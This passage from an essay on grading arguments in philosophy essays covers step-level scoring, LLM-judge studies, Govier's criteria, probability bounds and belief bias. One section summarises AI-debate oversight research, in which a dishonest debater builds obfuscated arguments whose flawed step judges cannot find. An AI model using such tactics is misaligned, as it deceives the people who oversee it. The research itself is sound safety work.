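Scoring is awkward even with a reference reconstruction. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. A judge model matched the answers to the reference and calculated F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's claims that match) and recall (the share of the reference claims that it found). Average F1 scores for twelve models ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect.

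The scoring caused much of this poor performance. Models often listed several conclusions when the reference had one. A model that lists four, one of them right, has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4. Models also split claims that the reference combined. One reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. A model that wrote one conclusion about deception and another about promises could score 0, even though the two together were equivalent to the reference. Other models lost marks for stating the conclusion more generally than the reference did.

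When Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to supply, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. Removing the source passage barely lowered scores and often raised them, probably because the models already knew these famous arguments. They would not already know a student's own argument. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater, and no people took the test for comparison, so it is hard to say what a good score would be. Still, the split conclusions point to a problem for essay grading. If a scheme counts matching steps, students gain marks for dividing their reasoning where the examiner happened to divide it.

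### Premises the writer leaves out

About 41 per cent of the premises were implicit in the 3,175 arguments that Ryu and colleagues reconstructed. Readers fill most such gaps without noticing. "Penguins are birds, so penguins have feathers" relies on "all birds have feathers", and it would be pedantic to deduct a mark for leaving that out. But a grader who supplies whatever premises an argument needs can repair any argument, including the last step of the donation essay, which the student wrote with one premise.

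4\. We ought to donate.
5\. So whoever does not donate is as blameworthy as someone who lets a child drown.

A generous grader could insert two more premises between these lines.

4a. People are equally blameworthy if they fail to prevent equally bad things that they could have prevented with equal sacrifice.
4b. Someone who does not donate fails to prevent something as bad as a child's drowning, which they could have prevented with the same sacrifice as a rescue.

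Line 5 now follows from 4a and 4b alone, so line 4 is no longer needed, and the repaired argument is hardly the student's any more.

An even quicker repair is to add "If we ought to donate, then whoever does not donate is as blameworthy as someone who lets a child drown." Ryu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in informal logic, use connecting premises of this form for every kind of non-deductive argument. Such a premise can be written for any conclusion, so a grader who always added one would give every inference full marks.

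The repair also replaces an error that the two graders from the first section agree on with a premise that they dispute. Both can see that line 4 doesn't establish line 5, so both would give the original step a low *inference score*, a rating of how well a step follows if what it rests on is true. After the repair, the inference can't be faulted, and the step's grade depends on the *premise score* for 4a, a rating of how acceptable that premise is in itself. The grader who thinks non-donors are as bad as the man at the pond might give it 0.9, and the grader who doesn't might give it 0.2.

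A sensible rule is therefore to score the inference as the student wrote it, and to supply a premise only if she commits to it elsewhere or if readers on both sides would grant it. Applying the rule takes judgement. Ryu and colleagues' system keeps formal fallacies invalid and makes every other argument valid, so it has to look for fallacies before it reconstructs an argument. This means it must judge the quality of an inference before it writes down the steps that a grader would score.

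Graders must also decide how many unstated premises to add. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), a language model receives a premise and a claim from an enthymeme (an argument with an unstated premise) and adds one, two or three premises to connect them, depending on the request. It can also add premises that make the stated premise count against the claim or neutral toward it, so the text alone does not determine which premises are missing.

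### Inferences that fall short of proof

Many inferences in an essay are meant to support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. The student might support premise 3 by induction, arguing that past aid programmes saved lives, so a donation now will probably save lives too. She might support premise 2 by appealing to the pond case and our reaction to it, or she might rely on the analogy between the pond and famine. If graders could only label these steps correct or incorrect, they would have to fail them all as invalid or ignore large differences in strength.

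A valid argument stays valid no matter what we add to it, but the inference from past aid programmes gets weaker if we learn that the charity has since lost most of its staff. A writer may raise and answer that problem two pages after the step it concerns. So an essay grader, unlike a process reward model, should read to the end before scoring anything.

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described everyday reasoning as a move from data to a claim. The writer relies on a *warrant*, a general rule that permits the move, and may offer backing for it. In Toulmin's best-known example, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that Harry is presumably a British subject, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda generally are. The word "presumably" is a qualifier, which shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim.

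In the donation essay, the warrant for line 5 would have to be something like 4a. A grader can ask whether the student states it, whether she backs it, and whether it supports a claim as strong as hers. She needs a warrant without exceptions to conclude that non-donors are always as blameworthy as the man at the pond, but a much weaker one would support the conclusion that they often deserve some blame. A marking scheme has to specify whether graders deduct marks for a bad warrant under the inference or under a premise, since otherwise they may penalize the student twice.

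The philosopher Trudy Govier gives three criteria for a good argument in her textbook *A Practical Study of Argument*. The premises should be *acceptable* (reasonable to believe) and *relevant* (they bear on the conclusion), and together they should provide *good grounds* (sufficient reason to accept the conclusion). Acceptability corresponds to the premise score, while relevance and good grounds correspond to the inference score. Line 4 is relevant to line 5, because whether someone had a duty bears on whether we should blame her, but line 4 falls well short of providing good grounds.

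Govier's criteria have two advantages for contested conclusions. They do not require an inference to be valid, and a premise need only be "reasonable to believe" rather than true. A grader who rejects premise 2 could therefore still find it acceptable, but she might not, and the criterion does not specify where to draw the line. The criteria also overlap. Irrelevant premises cannot provide good grounds, so a scheme that marks relevance and good grounds separately will penalize irrelevance twice.

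### A test of Govier's criteria

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used Govier's criteria to score how well language models defend their moral verdicts. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas chosen for having no clearly preferred answer. After a model gave its verdict and reasons, a judge model identified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy. Each type has a set of *critical questions* about the points where such arguments tend to fail. For an analogy, a natural question is whether the two cases differ in some way that matters. The model answered the questions, and two judge models scored each answer as meeting, partly meeting or not meeting each criterion, then scored the defence as a whole.

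The study did this for both the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it. Two judges scored each defence, which produced 6,778 sets of scores. Answers were almost always relevant, and their claims were usually acceptable. Most failures were on the "good grounds" criterion, or on whether the defence as a whole dealt adequately with the questions. "Good grounds" scored lowest for every type of argument, and no common type did much worse overall, so the method does not seem to penalise a model for reasoning from values rather than from consequences.

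Low-scoring defences were about as long as high-scoring ones, but used words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often. Models rarely contradicted themselves under questioning, and more often weakened the challenged claim. Henselmans and colleagues point out that their scoring detects this weakening but doesn't show whether it was justified. That is a serious limitation for philosophy, where narrowing a claim is often the right response to an objection, as when a student improves her essay by retreating from "always as blameworthy" to "sometimes as blameworthy".

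The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed somewhere in 89.6 per cent of cases, but they would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time by chance, because only about 18 per cent of the sets of scores included a failure. Human reviewers settled the disagreements, but agreement between two models does not show that either agrees with people in general. Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested, so each scored its own defences. However, GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences inadequate as a whole about as often as Claude did. None of the study's three hypotheses concerned whether judges score a defence higher when they share its verdict.

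### Credit on a supposition

Govier's criteria do not cover the case where a premise is doubtful but the reasoning from it is good. Mathematics examiners handle this with follow-through marks. An essay grader can do the equivalent by assuming the premises are true, scoring how well the conclusion follows, and scoring the premises separately. The grader who rejects premise 2 can then give full credit for the inference to the duty to donate. If the student went on to argue that the law should punish non-donors as it punishes people who let children drown, the grader would score that step as if line 5 were true, even though line 5 itself received a low score.

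A step's score depends on how the grader's question is worded. A grader might ask how likely the conclusion is, given the premises. Suppose the accepting grader is already 90 per cent sure that non-donors are as blameworthy as the man at the pond. He assumes that we ought to donate, asks how likely line 5 is, and still answers 90 per cent. The step then scores 0.9 even though its premise made the conclusion no more likely. It would be better to ask how much the premises should persuade a reader who has no view on the conclusion. Only experiments can show whether graders can set their own views aside in this way.

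Essays also need a safeguard like the one examiners apply when a slip makes a question easier, because a student can make any inference valid by assuming enough. For example, "We ought to do whatever Peter Singer recommends, and he recommends donating, so we ought to donate" would earn a full inference score, and its flaw would appear only in the premise score.

### Scoring a network

Some graders of mathematical proofs stop at the first error, because one bad step invalidates the proof. An essay usually gives more than one argument for its conclusion. The student might add that rich countries helped cause the poverty in question and so owe compensation. That argument can succeed even if premise 2 is false, but a grader who stopped at premise 2 would never reach it. Which error comes first also depends on the order of the paragraphs, and writers often put their conclusion first.

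Essays also contain claims that their writers reject. A student who writes "Some will say that we owe nothing to strangers" is stating an objection, so it would be a mistake to mark the sentence as a false step. The grader should ask whether she stated the objection fairly and whether her reply answers it. It is better to represent the essay as a graph, in which each claim is a point and each link shows one claim supporting or attacking another, and to score the links as well as the points.

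Rollout labels cannot provide these scores without an accepted final answer. Counting how often a model's continuations from premise 2 endorse the duty to donate would measure the model's tendency to endorse that duty, regardless of how good the premise is.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a grader scores premises 1 and 3 of the donation essay at 0.9 each and premise 2 at 0.5. The three rules from mathematics then produce very different results.

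| Rule | Result | How a writer can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5 | Improve the weakest step |
| Product | 0.405 | Improve any step, or state fewer |
| Mean | 0.77 | Improve any step, or add safe ones |

Using the lowest step score as the essay's score is simple and hard to game, but it ignores every other step. An essay with one weak step and nine excellent ones scores the same as an essay with ten equally weak steps.

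If each score is the probability that a premise is true given the ones before it, the product is the probability that all three are true. Because the inference to the duty to donate is valid, the duty is at least 40.5 per cent likely to hold, and may be more likely because it could hold for some other reason. The product is not a probability if 0.9 just means "very good". Multiplying the scores also penalizes longer arguments, which discourages students from stating their hidden premises.

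An essay can raise its mean score by adding safe premises. Seven more premises as safe as premise 1, at 0.9 each, would raise the mean from 0.77 to 0.86 without making premise 2 any less doubtful. Even counting the valid inference as a fourth step, with a score of 1, raises the mean from 0.77 to 0.83 but leaves the minimum and the product unchanged.

Separate lines of support need a different rule. Suppose the argument from premise 2 has a 0.5 chance of succeeding and the argument from compensation has a 0.4 chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

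1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7

This rewards a writer for finding a second good argument, as it should, but it also rewards her for piling up bad ones. Ten independent arguments with a 0.1 chance each would give 0.65. The arguments in an essay are also seldom independent. Suppose two arguments both rely on the claim that donations reach the people who need them, and that this claim has a 0.5 chance of being true. If the claim is true, the first argument is certain to succeed and the second has a 0.8 chance. Taken separately, they score 0.5 and 0.4, but both fail if the claim is false, so the true combined chance is 0.5.

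In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed criticisms from peer reviews of AI papers as arguments, then had people and models score every premise for factual accuracy from 1 to 5. They tried two ways of combining the scores. Under the first rule, an argument passed only if all its premises scored at least 3. The second rule averaged the scores but gave no weight to trivially true premises, which excluded many of the connecting premises that reconstruction had added.

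Models agreed with people much more about single premises than about whole arguments. On the 1 to 5 scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people rose from 0.12 for whole arguments to 0.39 for single premises, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement on pass or fail was higher for arguments graded by the all-premises rule than for single premises. Some of that gain may be an artefact of the measure, F1, which tends to rise when failures are more common, and an argument with several premises has more chances to fail. The average did about as well as single premises or slightly worse, because people and models disagreed about which premises were trivial.

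These results support scoring in parts, but most of the premises were claims about what a paper contained, which a grader could look up. Models agreed least with people on criticisms given without reasons. In about a third of those disagreements, the criticism expressed a value judgement or lacked the support needed to assess it. Premise 2 of the donation essay is also a value judgement, and splitting the essay into premises will not make that premise easier to check.

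### When nobody can find the faulty step

All these rules assume that graders can find the bad steps. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption can fail. They tested a method for supervising AI systems in which two debaters defend rival answers, break their arguments into smaller claims, and focus on one claim until a human judge can decide it. When people debated physics questions this way, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was wrong, though neither could identify the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

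They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. One of the two premises must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

The dishonest debater asserts a smaller claim that would support the wrong answer if it were true and has about an even chance of being true, then does the same again further down the argument. After enough rounds, the argument very likely contains a false claim somewhere among many true ones.

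Suppose an argument has twenty steps and exactly one is false. A grader who knows this, but not which step it is, should give each step a 0.95 probability of being true. The minimum and the mean are then 0.95 and the product is 0.36, although the chance that every step is true is zero. An honest argument with twenty slightly uncertain steps would get the same scores. Scoring each step separately leaves out what the grader knows about the steps together, which is that one must be false. Spot checks don't help much either, since checking five steps at random would find the error only a quarter of the time.

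Honest arguments can be just as long. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, an honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' probabilities for the most basic claims differed by at most about four percentage points, and a judge often had to be 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

A student essay is short enough for a grader to examine every step, so the problem is less severe than in a debate about physics. But a grader who rejects the duty to donate can still end up like the honest debater, confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say where the argument fails, with each premise seeming plausible on its own. She may be right to remain unconvinced, but under step-level grading she has no step to mark down. High step scores therefore show only that graders found few flaws in an argument, which may still have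 flaws they missed.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument if it is small enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make robustness a formal condition. In their version of debate, one AI system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other assigns each a probability. The first must then show that some probability is wrong in a particular direction, or it loses. They prove that this defeats obfuscated arguments on average, but it also rejects some correct ones. An honest argument is sure to win only if it is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to its conclusion. The proof also assumes that human judgement can settle the basic claims, which is doubtful for premise 2.

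A teacher could test whether an essay's total is stable by changing the step scores slightly. If each of twenty steps scores 0.95, their product is 0.36, but it falls to 0.12 at 0.90 and rises to 0.82 at 0.99. With three steps, the product ranges only from 0.73 to 0.97 over the same scores. Few graders could tell a 0.90 step from a 0.95 step in a philosophy essay, so a product over twenty of them gives very little information about the argument.

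## Can an inference be judged apart from one's view of the conclusion?

The two graders of the donation essay will agree on its inference scores only if they can keep their opinions of the conclusion out of the scoring. They seem able to do this when an argument is valid, because its validity does not depend on whether the conclusion is true. But if a grader is unsure whether an argument is valid, an implausible conclusion gives her some reason to suspect a mistake.

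### Rejecting the conclusion of a valid argument

Because the inference to the duty to donate is valid, the essay's three premises and the denial of that duty can't all be true. The grader who accepts the conclusion rejects the denial, while the other grader rejects premise 2, the principle about preventing bad things. Both agree that at least one of the four claims is false, which is all that a full score for the inference means.

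Someone who makes a *Moorean reply*, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, rejects a premise because she is surer that the conclusion is false than that the premise is true. Some philosophers of Moore's day argued that time is unreal. Moore replied that, if so, he had not eaten breakfast before lunch. He knew that he had, so he concluded that their argument had a false premise.

William Lycan defends this way of arguing in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, saying that a deductive proof is only "an invitation to compare plausibility" between its premises and the denial of its conclusion. One argument that time is unreal had the premise that being past or future is a property an event has by itself, not a relation to something else. Lycan thinks nobody could reasonably be more certain of that premise than of having had breakfast before lunch.

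The reply can sound dogmatic, as if Moore had decided to keep his common-sense beliefs whatever anyone said. Lycan answers that Moore let science correct common sense, as astronomy did when it showed that the earth moves. But he refused to give up an everyday belief for a philosophical premise with no evidence behind it. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* opposes this view and denies that common-sense claims are always more plausible than philosophical ones. It also criticises the related idea that we should keep our judgements about particular cases when they conflict with general principles.

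The rejecting grader may be relying on that idea. Perhaps she is certain that a neighbour who spent her savings on a holiday did nothing wrong, and rejects premise 2 because it implies otherwise. Her certainty is open to challenge, since the duty to donate is much less obviously false than the claim that Moore ate lunch first. But that challenge concerns premise 2, and the inference deserves the same score whether or not she is right to reject that premise.

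The Moorean reply is less helpful when a grader has to decide where to deduct marks. Moore could be sure that some premise was false without knowing which, and Lycan says he did not even need to know exactly what the premises were. A student given that feedback learns only that her teacher disagrees with her. The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested the further project of working out which premise to deny and why, and Lycan approves of it. A grader who scores premises separately has to do this too.

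### How much doubt the premises must carry

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how doubt about an argument's premises affects doubt about its conclusion. A person's *credence* in a claim is her confidence in it on a scale from 0 to 1, and her *uncertainty* is 1 minus her credence. Adams and Levine state the following bound for valid arguments.

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

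The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of each premise's chance of being false, so the conclusion's chance of being false can't be greater than that sum either.

Suppose a grader has credences of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.9 in the three premises of the donation essay. Her uncertainties of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.31, so her credence that we ought to donate should be at least 0.69. If the premises were independent, the chance that all three are true would be 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.71. The bound is slightly lower because it holds however the premises are related, including when no two can be false together.

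A grader whose credence in the duty to donate is 0.2 has an uncertainty of 0.8 about it, so her uncertainties about the premises must add up to at least 0.8 if she accepts the inference as valid. If she agrees with the first grader about premises 1 and 3, her credence in premise 2 can be at most 0.31. She could also spread her doubt evenly, with a credence of about 0.73 in each premise. But she can't consistently accept the inference, share the first grader's credences in all three premises and stay at 0.2 on the conclusion, so her disagreement with him belongs in the premise scores.

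The bound doesn't constrain a grader who agrees with the conclusion. He might believe in the duty to donate because of his religion and still think that premise 2 is false, so he can consistently give a low premise score to an essay whose conclusion he accepts.

The bound is also much weaker for long arguments. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each claim of the form "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.99. Together the claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine use this kind of case, known as the lottery paradox, to show that when every premise is highly probable, a conclusion can have zero probability only if it rests on many premises. Arguments with two to four premises, such as those in textbooks, are unlikely to lead from probable premises to a very improbable conclusion. The twenty steps at 0.95 in the previous section have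 uncertainties that add up to 1, so if they were the premises of a valid argument, the bound would not rule out any probability for its conclusion. A grader could think every premise very likely and the inference valid, and still reject the conclusion. Her disagreement would still be with the premises, but a doubt of 0.05 about each would be too small for a marking scheme to record.

### When an unlikely conclusion points to a flaw

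Adams's bound applies only if the argument is valid. A grader usually knows only that she has read the argument and found nothing wrong. In the donation essay, for example, premise 2 might be plausible only if "ought" means "it would be admirable to", while line 4 uses "ought" for a strict duty. The argument would then be invalid, but a quick reader would miss the change in meaning because the same word appears in both places.

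Longer reasoning is more likely to contain a hidden flaw. The physicist Richard Cox quotes the logician John Venn's observation that after a long and complicated deduction we can hardly feel as certain of the result as we did of the premises. If a hidden flaw is possible, the conclusion's plausibility is evidence about whether there is one, since only a flawed argument can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

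Suppose a grader has 100 arguments whose premises she accepts and whose inferences look fine. She expects 30 of them to contain a hidden flaw. The other 70 must have true conclusions. Flawed arguments reach true conclusions about half the time, so 15 of the 30 have true conclusions and 15 have false ones.

She picks one of the arguments and finds independent evidence against its conclusion, meaning evidence that bears on the argument only by bearing on the conclusion. If the evidence is four times as likely when the conclusion is false as when it is true, each case with a false conclusion should count four times as much as each case with a true one. The flawed arguments then have a weight of 15 + 4 × 15 = 75, and the valid ones keep their weight of 70, so the chance of a flaw is 75/145, or about 0.52. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, gives the same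 result if we set the likelihood of the evidence at 1 when the conclusion is true and 4 when it is false, which makes the average likelihood for a flawed argument 2.5.

P(flaw | evidence) = (0.3 × 2.5) / (0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.52

The table gives the results for other kinds of evidence.

| Independent evidence about the conclusion | Chance of a hidden flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Four to one against it | 0.52 |
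| Four to one in favour of it | 0.21 |
| Proof that it is false | 1 |
| Proof that it is true | 0.18 |

If the answer key gives 29 and a candidate has written 37, a mathematics examiner has proof that her conclusion is false, so he can be certain there is a mistake before he reads any of her working. The last row also has a mathematical equivalent, since a right answer makes a flaw less likely but doesn't rule it out.

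The two middle rows could describe two graders of an essay. A grader who rejects the conclusion and thinks the independent evidence is four to one against it should put the probability that the inference is valid at 0.48, while one who accepts the conclusion and thinks the evidence is four to one in favour should put it at 0.79. Neither has reasoned badly or read the essay carelessly. If an inference score is meant to be the probability that the step is valid, an agreement effect of 0.31 would be reasonable.

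The effect depends heavily on how likely a hidden flaw was to begin with. The step from the three premises to the duty to donate is short, and a grader who has checked that "ought" has the same meaning throughout might put the chance of a hidden flaw at 0.02. Four-to-one evidence against the conclusion would raise that only to about 0.05.

The calculation also assumed that the premises were true. If she is unsure of them, some of her suspicion should fall on them instead of the inference. Suppose there is an even chance that all the premises are true, whether or not the inference is flawed, and that the conclusion is true half the time unless all the premises are true and the inference is valid. The same evidence then raises the chance of a flaw from 0.30 to only 0.38, and lowers the chance that all the premises are true from 0.50 to 0.37. In the argument for a duty to donate, premise 2 is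 far more doubtful than the inference that uses it, so nearly all of the rejecting grader's suspicion should fall on that premise.

### Looking harder at unwelcome arguments

A grader who suspects a flaw in an argument can look for it rather than just lower her score. The philosopher Thomas Kelly illustrates the difference in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* with two versions of a story. In both, Socrates argues that human beings have immortal souls, and his friend Cebes is convinced that they don't. In the first version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, but he doesn't look for it. In the second, he has the same suspicion, so he reads the argument more closely and discovers that it uses a word in two senses.

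Cebes rejects the argument in both cases, and he would not have done so without his prior opinion. Kelly thinks he is entitled to reject it in the second case because his reason is the flaw, which his opinion about souls only helped him find. Someone who believed in immortal souls and noticed the same flaw would have just as good a reason to reject the argument. The rejecting grader can defend a deduction in the same way if she can point to the place where "ought" changes meaning, because the accepting grader can then check it.

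Kelly allows some exceptions to his verdict on the first Cebes. When the Greek philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible, Kelly thinks, his contemporaries were justified in concluding that his arguments were flawed, although they probably lacked the mathematics to say how. They knew that things move, much as the examiner knows that the answer is 29, whereas a grader who rejects a contested conclusion doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

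Kelly also sees nothing obviously wrong with spending more effort on arguments we disagree with. Scientists spend far more time trying to explain results that conflict with an accepted theory than results that fit it, and this seems sensible. How long to spend on an argument is a practical question that depends on what else we could do with the time, whereas how confident to be in a conclusion depends on the evidence.

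The psychologists Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, make the case by weighing effort against benefit. Looking for a fallacy takes effort, which is worthwhile only if there is a good chance of finding one. Suppose a search always finds a flaw if there is one, and the error this prevents is four times as bad as the effort of searching. A grader should then search whenever the chance of a flaw is above 0.25, so the grader at 0.52 should search and the one at 0.21 should not.

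Edwards and Smith add that this defends people only if they formed their original beliefs reasonably, and doubt that people always do so on issues such as abortion. They also found that people often attacked an unwelcome argument by repeating the same objection, which does not make the objection stronger. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) argues that Kelly's defence covers only people who are in a state of mind to evaluate the opposing evidence generously, and that for anyone else, close scrutiny is irrational for the same reasons as dogmatism.

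A more serious objection for graders is that if they scrutinize unwelcome arguments more closely, they miss more flaws in welcome ones. Suppose a grader marks 100 essays arguing for a duty to donate and 100 arguing against it, and 30 on each side contain a hidden flaw. She finds 80 per cent of the flaws in the essays she disagrees with and 40 per cent in the others, so she correctly marks down 24 essays on the side she rejects and 12 on the side she accepts. Nobody could successfully appeal those deductions, but 18 students on her own side keep marks they should have lost, compared with 6 on the other.

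Kelly accepts part of this objection. He imagines that all you know about a man called Leopold comes from someone who passes on the bad news about him and holds back the good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you discover this, and then you should adjust your opinion. Likewise, people who know that they look harder for flaws in opposing arguments should be less confident of the beliefs that have benefited from this.

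Kevin Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, explains how sensible searches for flaws in arguments can add up to a bias. He compares them to deciding whether an incomplete string of letters can be filled in to make a word. Finding a word settles the question, but if you don't find one, you may have missed it, so you should stay close to your original opinion. The same is true of looking for a flaw. Each search can be expected to make a person more accurate, but prior beliefs make flaws easier to recognise in opposing arguments than in congenial ones, so a long series of searches will predictably push her further towards the side she started on.

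Kelly and Dorst ask what it is reasonable to believe, but a grader also has duties to her students. She can decide which arguments deserve her time when she is making up her own mind about famine relief. But students on both sides are entitled to the same chance of having their mistakes caught or overlooked, so uneven scrutiny is unfair in marking even if it is a reasonable way to form beliefs.

### Counting the same view twice

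Even if a grader could justify every adjustment she made for an implausible conclusion, using her scores as evidence about that conclusion would still be a problem.

In the earlier example, a grader who accepts the premises puts the chance of a flaw at 0.3. Before she considers other evidence, her credence in the conclusion should be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. She should then count the four-to-one evidence against the conclusion only once, which lowers her credence to about 0.59.

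Now suppose she uses the evidence to raise the chance of a flaw to 0.52 and records 0.48 as her score for the inference. A colleague assumes the score reflects the argument alone. He calculates a credence of 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.74 in the conclusion, then lowers it to about 0.42 to account for the evidence against the conclusion. Because the evidence has now counted twice, his credence is below 0.5 when it should be above it.

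The grader can make the same mistake on her own. If she marks down arguments for the duty to donate because she doubts it, and later remembers those arguments as weak, she is using her doubt as evidence for itself. Someone who compared grades across many essays to find out which side of a debate has the better arguments would make the same mistake, since the grades would partly reflect which side the graders already favored. Koehler (1993) found that scientists rated reports they agreed with as higher in quality, so research reviews may have the same problem.

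Some psychologists have suggested that it is reasonable to give less weight to studies that conflict with a well-supported belief. Kelly replies that what a person ought to believe would then depend on which studies she happened to read first. Similarly, a grader with no opinion about donating might read two equally good essays, one on each side, be persuaded by the first, and mark down the second because its conclusion now seems unlikely. If she had read them in the opposite order, the other essay would have received the lower mark.

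Bayes' rule does not have this defect if she applies it to both essays. Each essay is evidence of a hidden flaw in the other, so she should revise the first mark too, and the two essays would then get equal marks. But revising every earlier mark whenever a new essay changes her mind is hardly practical, and few graders are likely to do it.

The evidence an inference score should include therefore depends on the score's purpose. Someone deciding whether to rely on an argument should use all the evidence, including how plausible the conclusion is. But a mark is supposed to reflect what the student contributed, so it should leave out the grader's independent evidence about famine relief. Other readers can then also combine the mark with their own evidence without counting anything twice.

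### Steps that only make a conclusion likely

A non-deductive step is harder to judge than a deductive one. If an inference is valid, its conclusion is certain given its premises, whatever else the grader believes, but how likely a non-deductive conclusion is given its premises depends on her other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white. A grader who knows that a bird's colour often varies between continents will find this inference weaker than a grader who doesn't.

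The student's inference from the success of past aid programmes to the effect of a donation now is of this kind. Suppose one grader believes that aid agencies have improved and another believes that governments have started to block them. The premise that past programmes worked doesn't settle which of them is right. Their beliefs about aid affect both how well they think the step follows and how plausible they find its conclusion, so a grader can't judge the step if she ignores everything that bears on the conclusion.

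According to Kelly, how strongly evidence supports an explanation also depends on which other explanations a person is aware of. Many organisms are well suited to their surroundings, and this seemed strong evidence for a divine designer until Darwin offered a different explanation. Kelly argues that the support would have weakened even if there had been no reason to prefer Darwin's explanation.

The pond case has this structure when a writer uses it to support premise 2. Almost everyone feels that they ought to rescue the child, and premise 2 would explain why. But so could other principles, for instance a duty to help people who are close by, or a duty to help when nobody else can. Bayesians often measure the strength of evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. This measure looks promising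 for graders because it leaves out how plausible they found the claim beforehand.

Suppose our reaction to the pond has a probability of 0.9 if premise 2 is true, 0.9 if a narrower duty of rescue is the right explanation instead, and 0.1 if there is no duty of rescue at all. The rejecting grader thinks a narrower duty is 80 per cent likely if premise 2 is false. In that case, she gives the reaction a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so her likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.74, or about 1.2. The accepting grader has hardly considered narrower duties and gives them 20 per cent, so his probability is 0.26 and his likelihood ratio is about 3.5. They disagree about how strong the evidence is, even though neither has used an opinion about how likely premise 2 is.

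The graders can resolve part of this disagreement. If the rejecting grader names the narrower duties she has in mind, as the second Cebes pointed out the word with two senses, the accepting grader can consider them too and may well decide that he scored the step too highly. But they may still disagree about how plausible those duties are, and careful reading won't settle that ethical disagreement.

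Kelly mentions a proposal, associated with the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, to judge arguments partly by their effect on an ideal audience of agnostics. This resembles the earlier suggestion of imagining a reader with no view on the conclusion. But an agnostic about the duty to donate still has beliefs about aid agencies and about what rescue requires, and each grader will tend to imagine an agnostic who shares her beliefs about these things.

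Edwards and Smith also distinguish between deductive and inductive inference. According to most theories, people judging whether an argument is deductively valid fall back on their beliefs as a shortcut when the logic becomes too hard. But belief influences judgements of inductive strength even when the arguments are very simple, and Edwards and Smith think this influence comes from the judgement process itself. If they are right, teaching graders more logic should reduce the influence of belief on deductive judgements but might do little about its influence on inductive ones.

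### Which scores can be separated from the grader's view

A grader can score the inference from the three premises to the duty to donate almost entirely independently of their view of the conclusion. The inference is short enough to check completely, and a grader who deducts marks can be asked to show where it fails. The same is true of the step to equal blame if the grader scores only whether line 5 must be true given line 4.

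The score for a long deduction, or for one whose key words may shift in meaning, can be only partly separated from the grader's view of the conclusion. She can keep her suspicion out of the score by deducting marks only for flaws she can identify, but her view will still influence how hard she looks for them. Non-deductive support, including the reasons a writer gives for premise 2, can also be judged only partly apart from that view. Graders can share their objections and rival explanations, but to judge relevance or good grounds, as Govier's criteria require, they must use beliefs that also bear on the conclusion.

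A score for whether a premise is true can't be separated from the grader's view at all. If the two graders disagree only about premise 2, they can't give it the same score for truth unless one of them gives a score he or she doesn't believe.

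## How much do people's beliefs shift their ratings of arguments?

The inferences in the donation essay are hard for both graders to score, because one has to credit a good step toward a conclusion she rejects and the other has to fault a bad step toward a conclusion he likes. Psychologists have tested people on both kinds of task for decades, and people often fail them. *Belief bias* is the tendency to accept arguments for believable conclusions and reject arguments for unbelievable ones, whatever their logic.

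### Logic against belief

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) studied belief bias with *syllogisms*, arguments that draw a conclusion about two groups of things from two premises. One pair of premises was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is plainly true but does not follow, because the premises allow expensive cigarettes to be the only addictive things. The researchers could make the believable conclusion follow instead of the unbelievable one by swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises.

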